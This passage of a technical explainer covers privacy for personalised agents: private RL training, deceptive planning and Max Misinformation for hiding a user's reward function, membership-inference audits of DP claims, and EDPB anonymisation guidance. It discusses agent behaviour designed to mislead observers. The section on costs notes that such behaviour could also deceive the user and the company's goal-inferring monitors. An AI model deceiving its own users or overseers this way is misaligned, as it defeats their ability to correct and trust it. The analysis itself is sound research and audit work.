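Privacy slowed learning more than batching did, although both privacy budgets were too large to rule out someone becoming nearly certain about a user's data. The measure shows when an agent stopped losing much reward, but not how much it had lost by then. The method also has to score every candidate at each update, which is easy for 243 functions but impossible for all the settings of a neural network.

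*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) presents a method that works with neural networks. The agent collects episodes from a group of users and computes the change to the policy that would have earned more reward. It then clips that change and adds noise, as DP-SGD does. PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy, and Rio and colleagues use the clipping limit both for this and for privacy.

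The agent then deletes the episodes. Each user's data directly affects only one update, so privacy budgets don't add up over the agent's lifetime as long as no user returns. The guarantee protects a user's whole episode and covers both the released policy and the actions. But PPO usually takes several steps on each group of episodes, and the budget for one update has to cover them all. Rio and colleagues say earlier private methods can't scale to real problems because those methods were built for tables or linear models. They report a limited loss of performance on standard benchmarks, but this is not yet evidence about an agent serving real customers.

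### When users return, lie or share an agent

The algorithms for tables of counts assume that each user has one episode. If Nadia uses the agent daily for a year, a budget of ε per episode becomes, by group privacy, a budget of 365ε for all her episodes together. The developer can keep her total at ε by treating all her episodes as one user's data, but this requires 365 times as much noise.

More use by the same people doesn't lower the bound on the loss that privacy adds per episode. If N people each use the agent m times, the privacy term in Qiao and Wang's joint bound becomes mS²AH³/ε. Spread over Nm episodes, that is S²AH³/(Nε) per episode for any m. In the example with ten states, a service with the same 10,000 customers stays at 6.25 per episode, above the maximum possible loss, no matter how long it runs. To lower that figure, it needs more customers, a simpler problem or a larger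 privacy budget. In Chowdhury and Zhou's recommendation problem, a trusted learner loses its advantage over shuffling when users return, and both bounds then grow about 22-fold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold.

The regret bounds also assume that all users in the same state respond with the same probabilities. If the state doesn't record that Nadia avoids alcohol, the agent learns what most people like and serves her badly. Her privacy guarantee still holds, because it doesn't depend on how users behave. But if her husband's answers also reflect her preferences, the guarantee has to cover both of them as a group.

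Dishonest ratings do more damage under local privacy. A central agent can check that a report contains one action per step and rewards between 0 and 1, so each fake account has no more influence than one person. Reports to a local agent contain large random errors by design. With five steps and ε = 1, Garcelon and colleagues' method adds Laplace noise with a scale of 30, so about 2% of honest entries are too high by more than 100. An honest user contributes at most five visits to an action before noise is added, but a liar who reports 100 would hardly stand out.

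A household agent is a harder problem, because a single action may serve several people. Suppose Nadia and her husband share an agent that adds up their rewards for each menu and orders the dinner with the higher total. He prefers the menu with wine by 2 points, and the agent orders the one without. He now knows that Nadia prefers the wine-free menu by at least 2 points. He can also overstate his preference to get the wine. By varying the number he reports, he can measure her preference, just as an observer could measure her dislike of wine by adjusting a discount.

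Joint differential privacy doesn't fit this situation. It exempts the actions taken for Nadia, but this dinner is also an action taken for her husband. Exempting the dinner would leave her with no protection from him, while covering it would mean the agent could only weakly favour the menu she wants. There are also no other users to hide her among, and central privacy reduced performance only slightly because the number of users was growing.

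The developer can treat the household's episodes as one user's data, which protects the household from strangers. Inside the household, the agent could at least avoid naming who asked for what. This doesn't help a couple, because each partner knows their own requests and can infer the other's. In a shared flat of five, someone who sees a wine-free order he didn't ask for knows only that it could have come from any of his four flatmates.

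## Changing an agent's behaviour to hide its reward function

When Nadia's agent orders a wine-free dinner, the caterer sees the order no matter how well the developer protected her data during training. To make its orders less informative, the agent has to behave differently, for example by sometimes choosing a menu she likes less. The aim is to keep most of her reward while making it hard for an observer to infer the reward function from the agent's actions.

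An agent can hide the truth, which the military strategists Bell and Whaley call *dissimulation*, or suggest something false, which they call *simulation*. If the agent orders every menu about equally often, the caterer learns little about Nadia's taste. If it orders wine often enough, he comes to believe she likes wine.

### Hiding the destination of a journey

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, studied how an agent can hide its destination. An observer has a list of possible destinations, each with its own reward function, and tries to identify the real one before the agent arrives. For each destination i, the agent has already learned Q_i(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s.

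Suppose Nadia's car is driving her to a dialysis clinic, and the observer thinks it could also be going to the library or the supermarket. For each destination, he adds up how far the car's actions so far fall short of the best route:

Δ_i = Σ [Q_i(s, a) − max_a′ Q_i(s, a′)].

If he initially considers all three equally likely, he gives each a probability proportional to e^Δ_i. A left turn that suits the clinic and the library but is worse by 2 for the supermarket gives probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%. A right turn that suits the clinic but is worse by 2 for the other two gives 79% for the clinic and 11% for each of the others.

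The *ambiguity model* looks at the actions that make progress towards the real destination and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain, here the left turn. It ignores a false destination while the car is moving away from it. Otherwise, the car might zigzag to keep all three plausible. The *irrationality model* adds detours that make no sense for any destination. It picks the action with the highest value of

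(1 − α) · Q′(s, a) + α · (1 − max_i Δ_i),

where Q′ is the value for the real destination, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α makes the journey more confusing and usually longer.

Liu and colleagues compared both models with an honest agent on 40 grid maps and 10 Pac-Man maps. After every tenth of the path, a program that didn't account for deception estimated the probability of each destination. The score was the probability of the likeliest false destination minus that of the real one, averaged along the path. A negative score means that, on average, the program gave the real destination a higher probability than any false one.

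| Agent | Average lead of the false destination | p-value against the honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | – |
| Ambiguity model | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Irrationality model, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.009 |
| Irrationality model, α = 0.5 | −0.009 | below 0.001 |

Even the most deceptive agent made the false destination only about as likely as the real one. The result for the ambiguity model is weak, because a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. The paper also labels the agent in the last row 0.6 in one place. With α = 0.5, some journeys were more than four times as long as the honest route. The ambiguity model took fewer steps than either version of the irrationality model.

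Liu and colleagues also showed partial paths to 69 online participants and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. Each participant judged 38 paths, which stopped a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance even for the honest agent. At three quarters, with three possible destinations, their accuracy was less than 3 points higher for the ambiguity model than for the honest agent. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to noise. Deception worked better with five destinations. The participants spent about 18 seconds on each path and had little incentive to be accurate, so a motivated observer might do better.

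This protection ends when the car arrives at the clinic, and an observer who watches again next week starts with what he learned this week. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested such an observer, a neural network that saw about half of each path and guessed among five destinations. After each guess, it learned the true destination and trained on the whole path. Over 400 journeys, it got better at guessing the destinations of the ambiguity model, whose routes hardly changed.

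Their own planner, DeMP, adjusts its policy after every journey. After every two journeys, it also adjusts the policy it starts from, to anticipate what the observer will learn next. DeMP hid the destination better than the alternatives throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. But in a version where pirates chased the agent towards its predicted destination, the pirates caught the agent more often over time, whichever method it used. DeMP also needs to see the observer's predictions after each journey, which a caterer would have no reason to share.

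### Acting as randomly as a minimum reward allows

Nadia's taste in food shows in many separate orders, so hiding a single destination doesn't help. *Maximum-entropy randomisation*, a method from 2006, makes the agent act as randomly as a minimum reward allows. It chooses the policy π that maximises the entropy

H(π), subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min,

where the user or developer sets the minimum, E_min.

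Suppose Nadia's rewards for menus A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Always ordering A earns 2, and ordering at random earns 1 on average. If she accepts an average of 1.32, the most random policy with that average orders A 50.6% of the time, B 30.7% and C 18.6%. The logarithms of the ratios of A's share to B's and B's share to C's are both about 0.5, so the caterer concludes that the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, which are half the true rewards and in the right order.

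Chirra and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in tasks with many steps, for any minimum above what random actions would earn. The proof has three steps:

1. *Randomising only rescales the reward.* The expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, and entropy is strictly concave. The solution therefore also maximises E_π[λr] + H(π) for some positive number λ. This makes it the ordinary maximum-entropy policy for the reward function λr. In the example, λ is 0.5.
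2. *The observer finds a reward function that fits.* Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning returns a function r̃ whose own maximum-entropy policy is the one he observed. λr and r̃ therefore lead to the same policy.
3. *Both functions rank policies alike.* By a theorem of Skalse and Abate, two reward functions with the same maximum-entropy policy put all possible policies in the same order. Multiplying r by λ doesn't change its order either, so r̃ ranks every policy as Nadia's true rewards do.

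Accepting a lower reward makes λ smaller, which shrinks the recovered rewards but never reorders them. However, the proof assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. A caterer has to estimate it by counting orders, and the extra randomness means he needs to count more of them. The last column shows how many orders he needs for a 95% chance of seeing B more often than C.

| λ | Average reward | Share of orders for A, B and C | Rewards recovered | Orders needed |
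|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 2, 1, 0 | about 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 1, 0.5, 0 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 36.7%, 33.2%, 30.1% | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | about 1,700 |

With λ = 0.1, the order of B and C stays hidden for years, but Nadia's dinners are hardly better than random ones. In longer tasks, each demonstration contains many choices, so an observer may need very few demonstrations. When Chirra and colleagues gave an observer ten demonstrations, the best policy for the rewards the observer recovered earned almost the maximum under the true rewards, even when E_min was very low.

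### Max Misinformation

Chirra and colleagues propose an alternative called Max Misinformation, which suggests false preferences instead of adding randomness. It uses an *anti-reward*, r⁻, which pays the agent for doing what its user's best policy would avoid. The agent maximises

E_π[r⁻], subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min.

This is equivalent to maximising E_π[λr + r⁻] for a suitable λ. The observed behaviour reflects a mixture of r and r⁻, so the proof that the observer recovers the true order no longer applies.

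The effect depends on the anti-reward. All three policies below give Nadia an average reward of 1.32.

| Policy | A | B | C | Order the caterer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy randomisation | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | A, B, C (correct) |
| Max Misinformation with an anti-reward for C | 66% | 0% | 34% | A, C, B |
| Max Misinformation with an anti-reward for B | 32% | 68% | 0% | B, A, C |

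An anti-reward for C doesn't hide Nadia's favourite menu, but it does hide how she ranks the other two. An anti-reward for B hides her favourite. A developer therefore has to know which preference to keep secret before choosing an anti-reward.

Chirra and colleagues generate anti-rewards automatically in two ways. The *occupancy-based* version is based on how often a policy takes each action in each state. It gives high values to actions that are common under some other policy but rare under the best policy, finds the policy that maximises those values, and repeats. The *trajectory-based* version sets the anti-reward to r⁻ = −log π*(a|s), where π* is a nearly optimal policy with a little randomness.

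The trajectory-based formula has a weakness that the paper doesn't mention. Chirra and colleagues suggest using a maximum-entropy policy for π*. For such a policy with randomness β,

−log π*(a|s) = [−r(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]]/β.

Over a whole episode, the V terms add up to a constant, so the total anti-reward is just the total true reward reversed. Every policy that earns exactly the minimum therefore has the same total anti-reward. With β = 0.5, all three policies in the table score 1.50, including the one that reveals the full order. Because they tie, how much the agent hides depends on how the software chooses among them.

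### How well it hid the rewards

Chirra and colleagues tested Max Misinformation in four kinds of environment. In Frozen Lake and Four Rooms, an agent moves around a grid whose cells have different values. In Cyber Security, a network administrator switches between configurations that differ in how hard they are to attack. The fourth kind was randomly generated, with 28 to 40 states.

In the rollout test, a policy trained on the recovered rewards earned much less when the agent had used Max Misinformation than when it had used maximum-entropy randomisation. Chirra and colleagues also measured correlation and EPIC distance, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and about 0.71 for an unrelated function. The observer in the table knew exactly how often the agent took each action in each state. The occupancy-based column uses one of several variants.

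| Environment | Maximum-entropy randomisation | Max Misinformation, trajectory-based | Max Misinformation, occupancy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Frozen Lake, 5×5 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Frozen Lake, 10×10 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Four Rooms, 9×9 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Four Rooms, 13×13 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Cyber Security | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Max Misinformation hid the rewards better than maximum-entropy randomisation in every environment except Cyber Security. Chirra and colleagues write that it did better there too, but the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.09 with the true ones under maximum-entropy randomisation, compared with 0.22 and 0.46 under the two versions of Max Misinformation. Protection was also incomplete in the random environments, where the correlation was still 0.58 under the trajectory-based version.

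The values in the first column are higher than we would expect from the proof. An observer who recovered the exact order of all policies should have come close to an EPIC distance of 0, but he did so only in the random environments. The information was in the agent's behaviour, so his algorithm most likely didn't extract all of it. A better algorithm might also recover more from Max Misinformation.

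### Observers who expect to be misled

Chirra and colleagues also tested two observers who knew that the agent was visiting misleading places. Both divided the agent's activity into clusters and fitted rewards to only one cluster. One observer used the busiest cluster and the other picked one at random. Both did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

These observers knew that the agent was deceiving them but made little use of how it did so. If the caterer knows that the agent mixes its user's favourite menu with her least favourite, he can infer from 66% A and 34% C that B is in the middle, and so recover the true order. A fair test would give the observer the algorithm and let him search for reward functions that would have produced the behaviour.

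Max Misinformation can also make the agent predictable, because its policies are mostly deterministic. Chirra and colleagues suggest switching at random between several policies with different anti-rewards, which preserves the minimum reward but takes more computation. They also tried adding randomness to the actions of a single policy, which needs less computation but can push the reward slightly below the minimum. Both methods hid the rewards about as well as the original.

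### The case against noise

Chirra and colleagues argue that differential privacy is unsuitable for hiding a reward function. It makes similar reward functions hard to tell apart, but similar functions often rank the options in the same order. If neighbouring functions differ by at most 0.4 for any menu, every neighbour of (2, 1, 0) still ranks A above B and B above C. An observer who can't tell these neighbours apart still knows Nadia's order.

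But a small privacy budget still makes it hard to tell whether the user prefers A or B, because swapping their rewards takes only three steps between neighbouring reward functions. With ε = 0.1, an observer who starts out 50% sure that she prefers A can end up at most 57% sure which of the two she prefers.

Their practical objections are stronger. Noise-based methods don't let the user set a minimum reward, and in Four Rooms the reward varied widely between runs as the noise increased. They also cite the FrozenLake experiment by Prakash and colleagues. In that experiment, a method that added noise to the value function earned much less reward than the others, and its reconstructions stayed the same at every budget.

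The trajectory-based version of Max Misinformation did about as well as this noise method, or slightly better. Its EPIC distances were 0.58 in random environments, 0.69 in Four Rooms and 0.72 in Frozen Lake, against 0.58, 0.67 and 0.67 for noise. The occupancy-based version did worse than noise in all three, at 0.39, 0.62 and 0.57. These averages don't show how much reward each method kept, so they can't establish which offers the better trade-off between privacy and reward.

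### Limiting the reward lost to deception

Later work gives developers more control over what the observer believes. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of deception. *Diversionary* deception leads the observer to any false conclusion, *targeted* deception leads the observer to a particular false conclusion, and *equivocal* deception makes a real and a false goal look equally likely. Each kind adds a term to the agent's objective, with a weight β that sets how much deception matters relative to reward.

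For equivocal deception, the agent maximises

reward − β · D²,

where D is the difference between its expected visits to the real and false goals, with later visits counting for less. The best deceptive policy must score at least as high as the best honest one. It therefore can't lose more reward than the penalty the honest policy would have paid. If the honest policy earns 100 and has D = 8, then β = 0.1 costs at most 6.4% of the reward.

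Kim and colleagues tested their methods in a simulated computer network, where an attacker used inverse reinforcement learning to find the real agents among decoys. All three kinds of deception misled the attacker while keeping at least 98% of the reward. But the decoys' rewards were only 1% of the real agents', so changing the decoys' behaviour lost almost no reward. Nadia's agent has no decoys, so it would have to change dinners that matter to her.

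More deception didn't always work better. When diversionary deception was used with one real agent among five, one type of attacker found the real agent in 100 of 100 runs for β up to 0.3. He never found it at 0.4 or 0.5, but at 0.9 he found it in 42 runs, about twice as often as by guessing. Even a success rate of zero leaks information, because an attacker who knows that his first guess is always wrong can rule it out and raise his chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

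Other researchers have applied the idea to radar, where an adversary who infers a radar's goal can predict its behaviour and jam it. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) mask the goal by having the radar choose slightly worse responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains how to select these responses. The adversary looks for goals that would make the radar's choices rational, so the radar picks responses that only just pass this test for its true goal.

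### What deception costs users and operators

All these methods make the agent serve its user less well, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an honest agent may be better when privacy matters little. Chirra and colleagues set a minimum average reward, and Kim and colleagues limit the loss. But a minimum average doesn't limit how bad a single dinner can be. The policy that orders A and C gives Nadia her least favourite menu a third of the time. If that menu includes wine and she avoids alcohol for religious or medical reasons, better dinners on other days don't make up for it. The developer could forbid wine, but then the agent's orders would reveal that she avoids it.

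The user also gets no formal guarantee against an observer the developer didn't foresee. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the observer program in their tests did not allow for deception. Chirra and colleagues designed their anti-rewards without a particular inference algorithm in mind and tested them against several observers, but proved no limit on what others could learn. Kim and colleagues proved limits on how much reward the agent loses, but not on how much an observer learns. By contrast, an agent that randomises each order with a fixed privacy budget limits what any observer can learn, even one who knows the method, but it has to get some orders wrong.

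Behaviour that misleads a caterer can also mislead Nadia or the company that runs her agent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, points out that the observer may be a human, another agent or a monitoring system. Nadia might see wine in her order history, conclude that the agent has misunderstood her and correct the agent. If the company checks agents by inferring their goals from their actions, it would infer the wrong goals. If the developer trains the next reward model on past orders, the misleading ones will distort it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chirra and colleagues address this problem. The agent could keep a private record of which orders were meant to mislead, but anyone who obtained that record could use it to filter those orders out.

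These experiments used grids, games, small random environments and simulated networks, where the developer can write down the states and rewards. None used a language-model agent. An agent that orders dinner by email also reveals preferences through its wording. Ordering the menu with wine won't mislead the caterer if the same message asks him to replace the wine with juice. The closest evidence for language-model agents comes from Jeong and colleagues, who tested decoy requests on web research agents. The decoys hid the user's question better than her traits.

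## Checking a privacy claim before release

A privacy claim such as "trained with ε = 8" has no definite meaning on its own. The developer also has to state whose data the claim covers, which part of that data it covers, how many updates it applies to, and which observer it protects against.

### Reading "trained with ε = 8"

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, explains how to read claims of differential privacy. The final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST Special Publication 800-226. NIST said the changes made the language more precise.

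Near and Darais consider the unit of protection more important than ε in many ways. To check it, they recommend writing the feared disclosure as two hypotheses and asking whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours. Suppose an observer wants to know whether Nadia picked the wine-free menu in all 40 of her comparisons or in only half of them. If ε = 8 covers everything she contributed, the two datasets are neighbours and the budget of 8 applies. If it covers a single choice, the datasets are 20 choices apart and the budget becomes 20 × 8 = 160.

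Limits on how much data each user contributes in a given period can also mislead. A monthly limit protects what Nadia did in one month, but not a habit that recurs every month, such as never ordering wine.

The budget may also describe only one training run, in which case the total grows with every retraining on the same data.

The claim also needs a value for δ. Many developers track privacy loss in another form and convert it to ε at the end, and the result depends on the δ they choose. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee becomes ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. With δ = 10⁻⁵, which they consider reasonable in most cases, ε is about 2.2. Near and Darais advise developers to publish the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion.

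Finally, the guarantee limits only what an observer can learn from the private model. It doesn't protect the raw choices on the developer's servers or cover a second model that the developer trained on the same choices without noise.

Consider this invented claim:

> Our shopping assistant learns with differential privacy at ε = 0.5, so nobody can find out what you like.

The number looks much stricter than 8. But suppose the company randomises only which of two products a user preferred, and retrains every month on all stored choices with fresh noise. After a year, a choice from January has a total ε of 6, which lets an observer who started at 50% become up to 99.8% sure of it. For a user with 50 such choices, the total is 300. A correct version would be:

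> Each month we retrain our shared model and randomise the record of which of two products you preferred, at ε = 0.5 per choice. The total ε for one choice can reach 6 after a year, and we offer no meaningful guarantee for all your choices together. This protects you from people who see our models. It doesn't cover your searches, the fact that you took part, our own access to your choices, or what shops learn when the assistant buys for you.

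### From a guarantee to a limit on attacks

A privacy guarantee limits how well any membership test can do. Let D be a dataset that includes Nadia's data and D′ the same dataset without it. An attack examines the trained model and either flags Nadia as a member or doesn't. Let S be the set of models that would make it flag her. Its true positive rate (TPR) is P[M(D) ∈ S] and its false positive rate (FPR) is P[M(D′) ∈ S]. Differential privacy applies to every set of outputs, including S, so

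TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also applies to the models that don't make the attack flag her. With the two datasets swapped, this gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

The table shows the largest share of members that an attack can find under both limits when δ is negligible.

| ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
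| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |

A privacy budget of ε = 8 barely limits an observer who accepts a 1% false-positive rate, but it still restricts one who can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many deployments use values up to 20, and that how well these protect depends heavily on the situation.

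An evaluator can also run the calculation backwards. An attack with a given TPR and FPR implies that

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ)/FPR].

If an attack identifies 20% of members with a false positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer who claimed ε = 1 would have to look for an error in the proof, the software or the audit.

This figure ignores sampling error. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the two rates correspond to 200 correct flags and 10 false ones. The 95% intervals extend down to 17.6% for the TPR and up to 1.8% for the FPR, so the audit supports only ε ≥ 2.3. With 100 members and 100 non-members, it supports only ε ≥ 0.8.

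Sample size also limits how large an ε an audit can detect. Even if an attack flags all 1,000 members and no non-members, the true FPR could be as high as 0.37%. That result shows only that ε is at least about 5.6, so no audit of this size can refute a claim of ε = 8.

### Planting records to audit private training

Auditors often can't tell whether real members and non-members are comparable. They can avoid this problem by planting invented records:

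1. The auditor writes 1,000 unusual records in the unit that the guarantee covers. For a user-level guarantee, each record is an invented user with a full set of comparisons.
2. The auditor flips a coin for each record and adds it to the training data if the coin lands heads.
3. The developer trains the model with the same software and settings as for the release.
4. The auditor scores all 1,000 records, picks the 100 with the most extreme scores and guesses how each coin landed.

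The records should be unusual because the guarantee has to hold even for the user who affects the model most. One candidate is the record of an invented user who always prefers the more expensive of two identical products.

For label privacy, the auditor instead adds every planted comparison to the training data and uses the coin to decide which response to record as preferred.

If the guarantee holds and δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even if the auditor knows how all the other coins landed. At ε = 1, the auditor should get at most about 73 of 100 guesses right on average, and has less than a 5% chance of getting 81 or more. If the auditor gets 90 right, the claim is almost certainly false, and ε is probably at least 1.6. This calculation works with a single trained model, but the intervals for TPR and FPR assume that the results for different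 records are independent, which may not be true when the same model trained on all of them.

A stronger attack lets an audit detect more of the true ε. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* compares two ordinary membership tests, which found 14.0% and 1.8% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. These results imply an ε of at least 4.9 and 2.9, respectively, before accounting for sampling error.

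### Why a failed attack proves little

If the auditor gets only 52 of 100 guesses right, the training may be very private or the attack may be weak. An attack can only establish a lower bound on ε, so developers need a proof to establish an upper bound.

The attacker in the test should know how the defence works. Suppose one in five of an agent's orders is a decoy, which the agent returns a week later. An attack that treats every order as real will do worse than before, but a shop that knows about the decoys can ignore returned orders and do as well as it did without them. The test should therefore give the attacker the agent's code and settings, and withhold only the random numbers the agent used.

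The developer should also report results for the most exposed users separately. Suppose an attack always identifies 10 of 1,000 members and flags 1% of everyone else, members and non-members alike. It flags about 2% of members overall, which shows only that ε is at least 0.7, even though those ten people have no protection against it. The evaluator can choose groups before the test, such as users with rare tastes or many comparisons, and match each group with similar non-members.

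A single training run can't reliably identify the exposed users, as the studies of LiRA showed. Jebreel and colleagues cite a comparison of six attacks in which, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, typically less than 40% of the records flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. An evaluator should therefore use some training runs to find exposed users and others to confirm that they are exposed.

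Each model update also needs a new privacy test. An attacker who kept the previous model can compare it with the new one, and data from any user who joined between the two versions will have contributed to the difference. The test should therefore give the attacker both versions.

Repeating the whole audit every month may cost too much. Jebreel and colleagues found that the success of the LiRA attack was closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data. A developer can compute this ratio after every update and run a full audit when it rises. The study used classifiers of images and purchase records, so the developer first has to check that the relationship holds for a preference model. Because the ratio is based on average losses, it can also stay low when a few users are exposed.

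### What European regulators ask for

In the EU, a developer may also want to claim that a model is anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), national regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

A model counts as anonymous only if both the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are insignificant. This applies to every person in the training data, so a low average likelihood isn't enough. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the relevant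 safeguards, but doesn't set a maximum ε or a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

Some models can't qualify as anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate their voice. The same reasoning probably applies to an adapter trained on Nadia's choices to predict what she wants. The developer can still use the adapter, but has to comply with the GDPR when doing so.

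The EDPB also holds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. It lists membership and attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks developers could test for. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. They should look for records of what kinds of attackers the developer assumed, who ran the tests, when and how, and the results. If the records don't show that the developer took effective measures, a regulator may conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

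This standard concerns only people whose data trained the model, so it doesn't cover what an agent reveals to a caterer.

The EDPB has since drafted broader guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and adopted it for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The consultation runs until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the text may still change.

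Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) summarises three criteria from the draft guidelines. The data must not contain a combination of values that is unique to one person, allow anyone to link two records about the same person, or support a specific and meaningful inference. Data that meet all three may count as anonymous, and other data need further assessment. A file of personal reward weights would probably fail the first criterion even without names, because few users have exactly the same weights.

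Whether data counts as anonymous can also depend on who holds it. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone, but personal data for the organisation that kept the key. According to Mondaq, the EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper, so a model that passes a privacy check today may fail one later.

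### A release decision for a shopping agent

Suppose a company wants to release a shopping agent. Its shared reward model learned from 30,000 users' choices between products, with user-level differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The company also stores each user's personal reward weights on its servers. The agent runs on the user's computer, visits shops and bargains with them.

Before testing, the company writes down what would block the release. Three of the tests measure how much an observer gains over a baseline, and the company allows a gain of up to 5 percentage points. With 1,000 users in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points. The table gives the invented results.

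| Secret | Observer | Test | Release blocked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user took part | Anyone with the shared model | Guess the coins for 100 of 1,000 planted users | 81 or more right | 68 right |
| Her choice in one comparison | Anyone with the shared model | Predict it with models trained with and without her data | Gain above 5 points, overall or in a group chosen in advance | 1 point overall, 3 for users with rare tastes |
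| Her reward weights, including her price limit | A shop that bargains with the agent | Reconstruct them from 20 offers and predict other choices | Accuracy more than 5 points above that of an average user's weights | 84%, against 66% |
| Her religion or health | Her broadband provider | Predict it from a week of visited domains | Gain above 5 points over another user's traffic, overall or in a group chosen in advance | 2 points overall, 21 for users who made a related request |

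The company can't release this version. The shared model passed both of its tests, but the agent failed the other two.

The company changes the agent so that it downloads all offers, applies the price limit itself and never answers more than one counter-offer from the same shop. The company then repeats the test with a shop that knows these rules. The reconstruction is now right 70% of the time, 4 percentage points above the baseline, so the agent passes.

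The company then sends the agent's traffic through a VPN, but this only moves the problem to the VPN operator, whose gain for users who made a related request is again 21 points. The company decides to release the agent without support for requests about health or religion. It also has to test whether the agent reliably recognises and refuses these requests, because missing even one could reveal the user's condition.

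Good scores wouldn't be enough if the company had tested a different version from the one it plans to release, or had already published a non-private model trained on the same choices. The company can't call the personal weights anonymous, and has to tell users that its staff can read them. If it retrains the shared model on the same users next quarter, again at ε = 1, the total ε rises to 2. It then has to repeat all four tests, giving the attacker both versions of the model.
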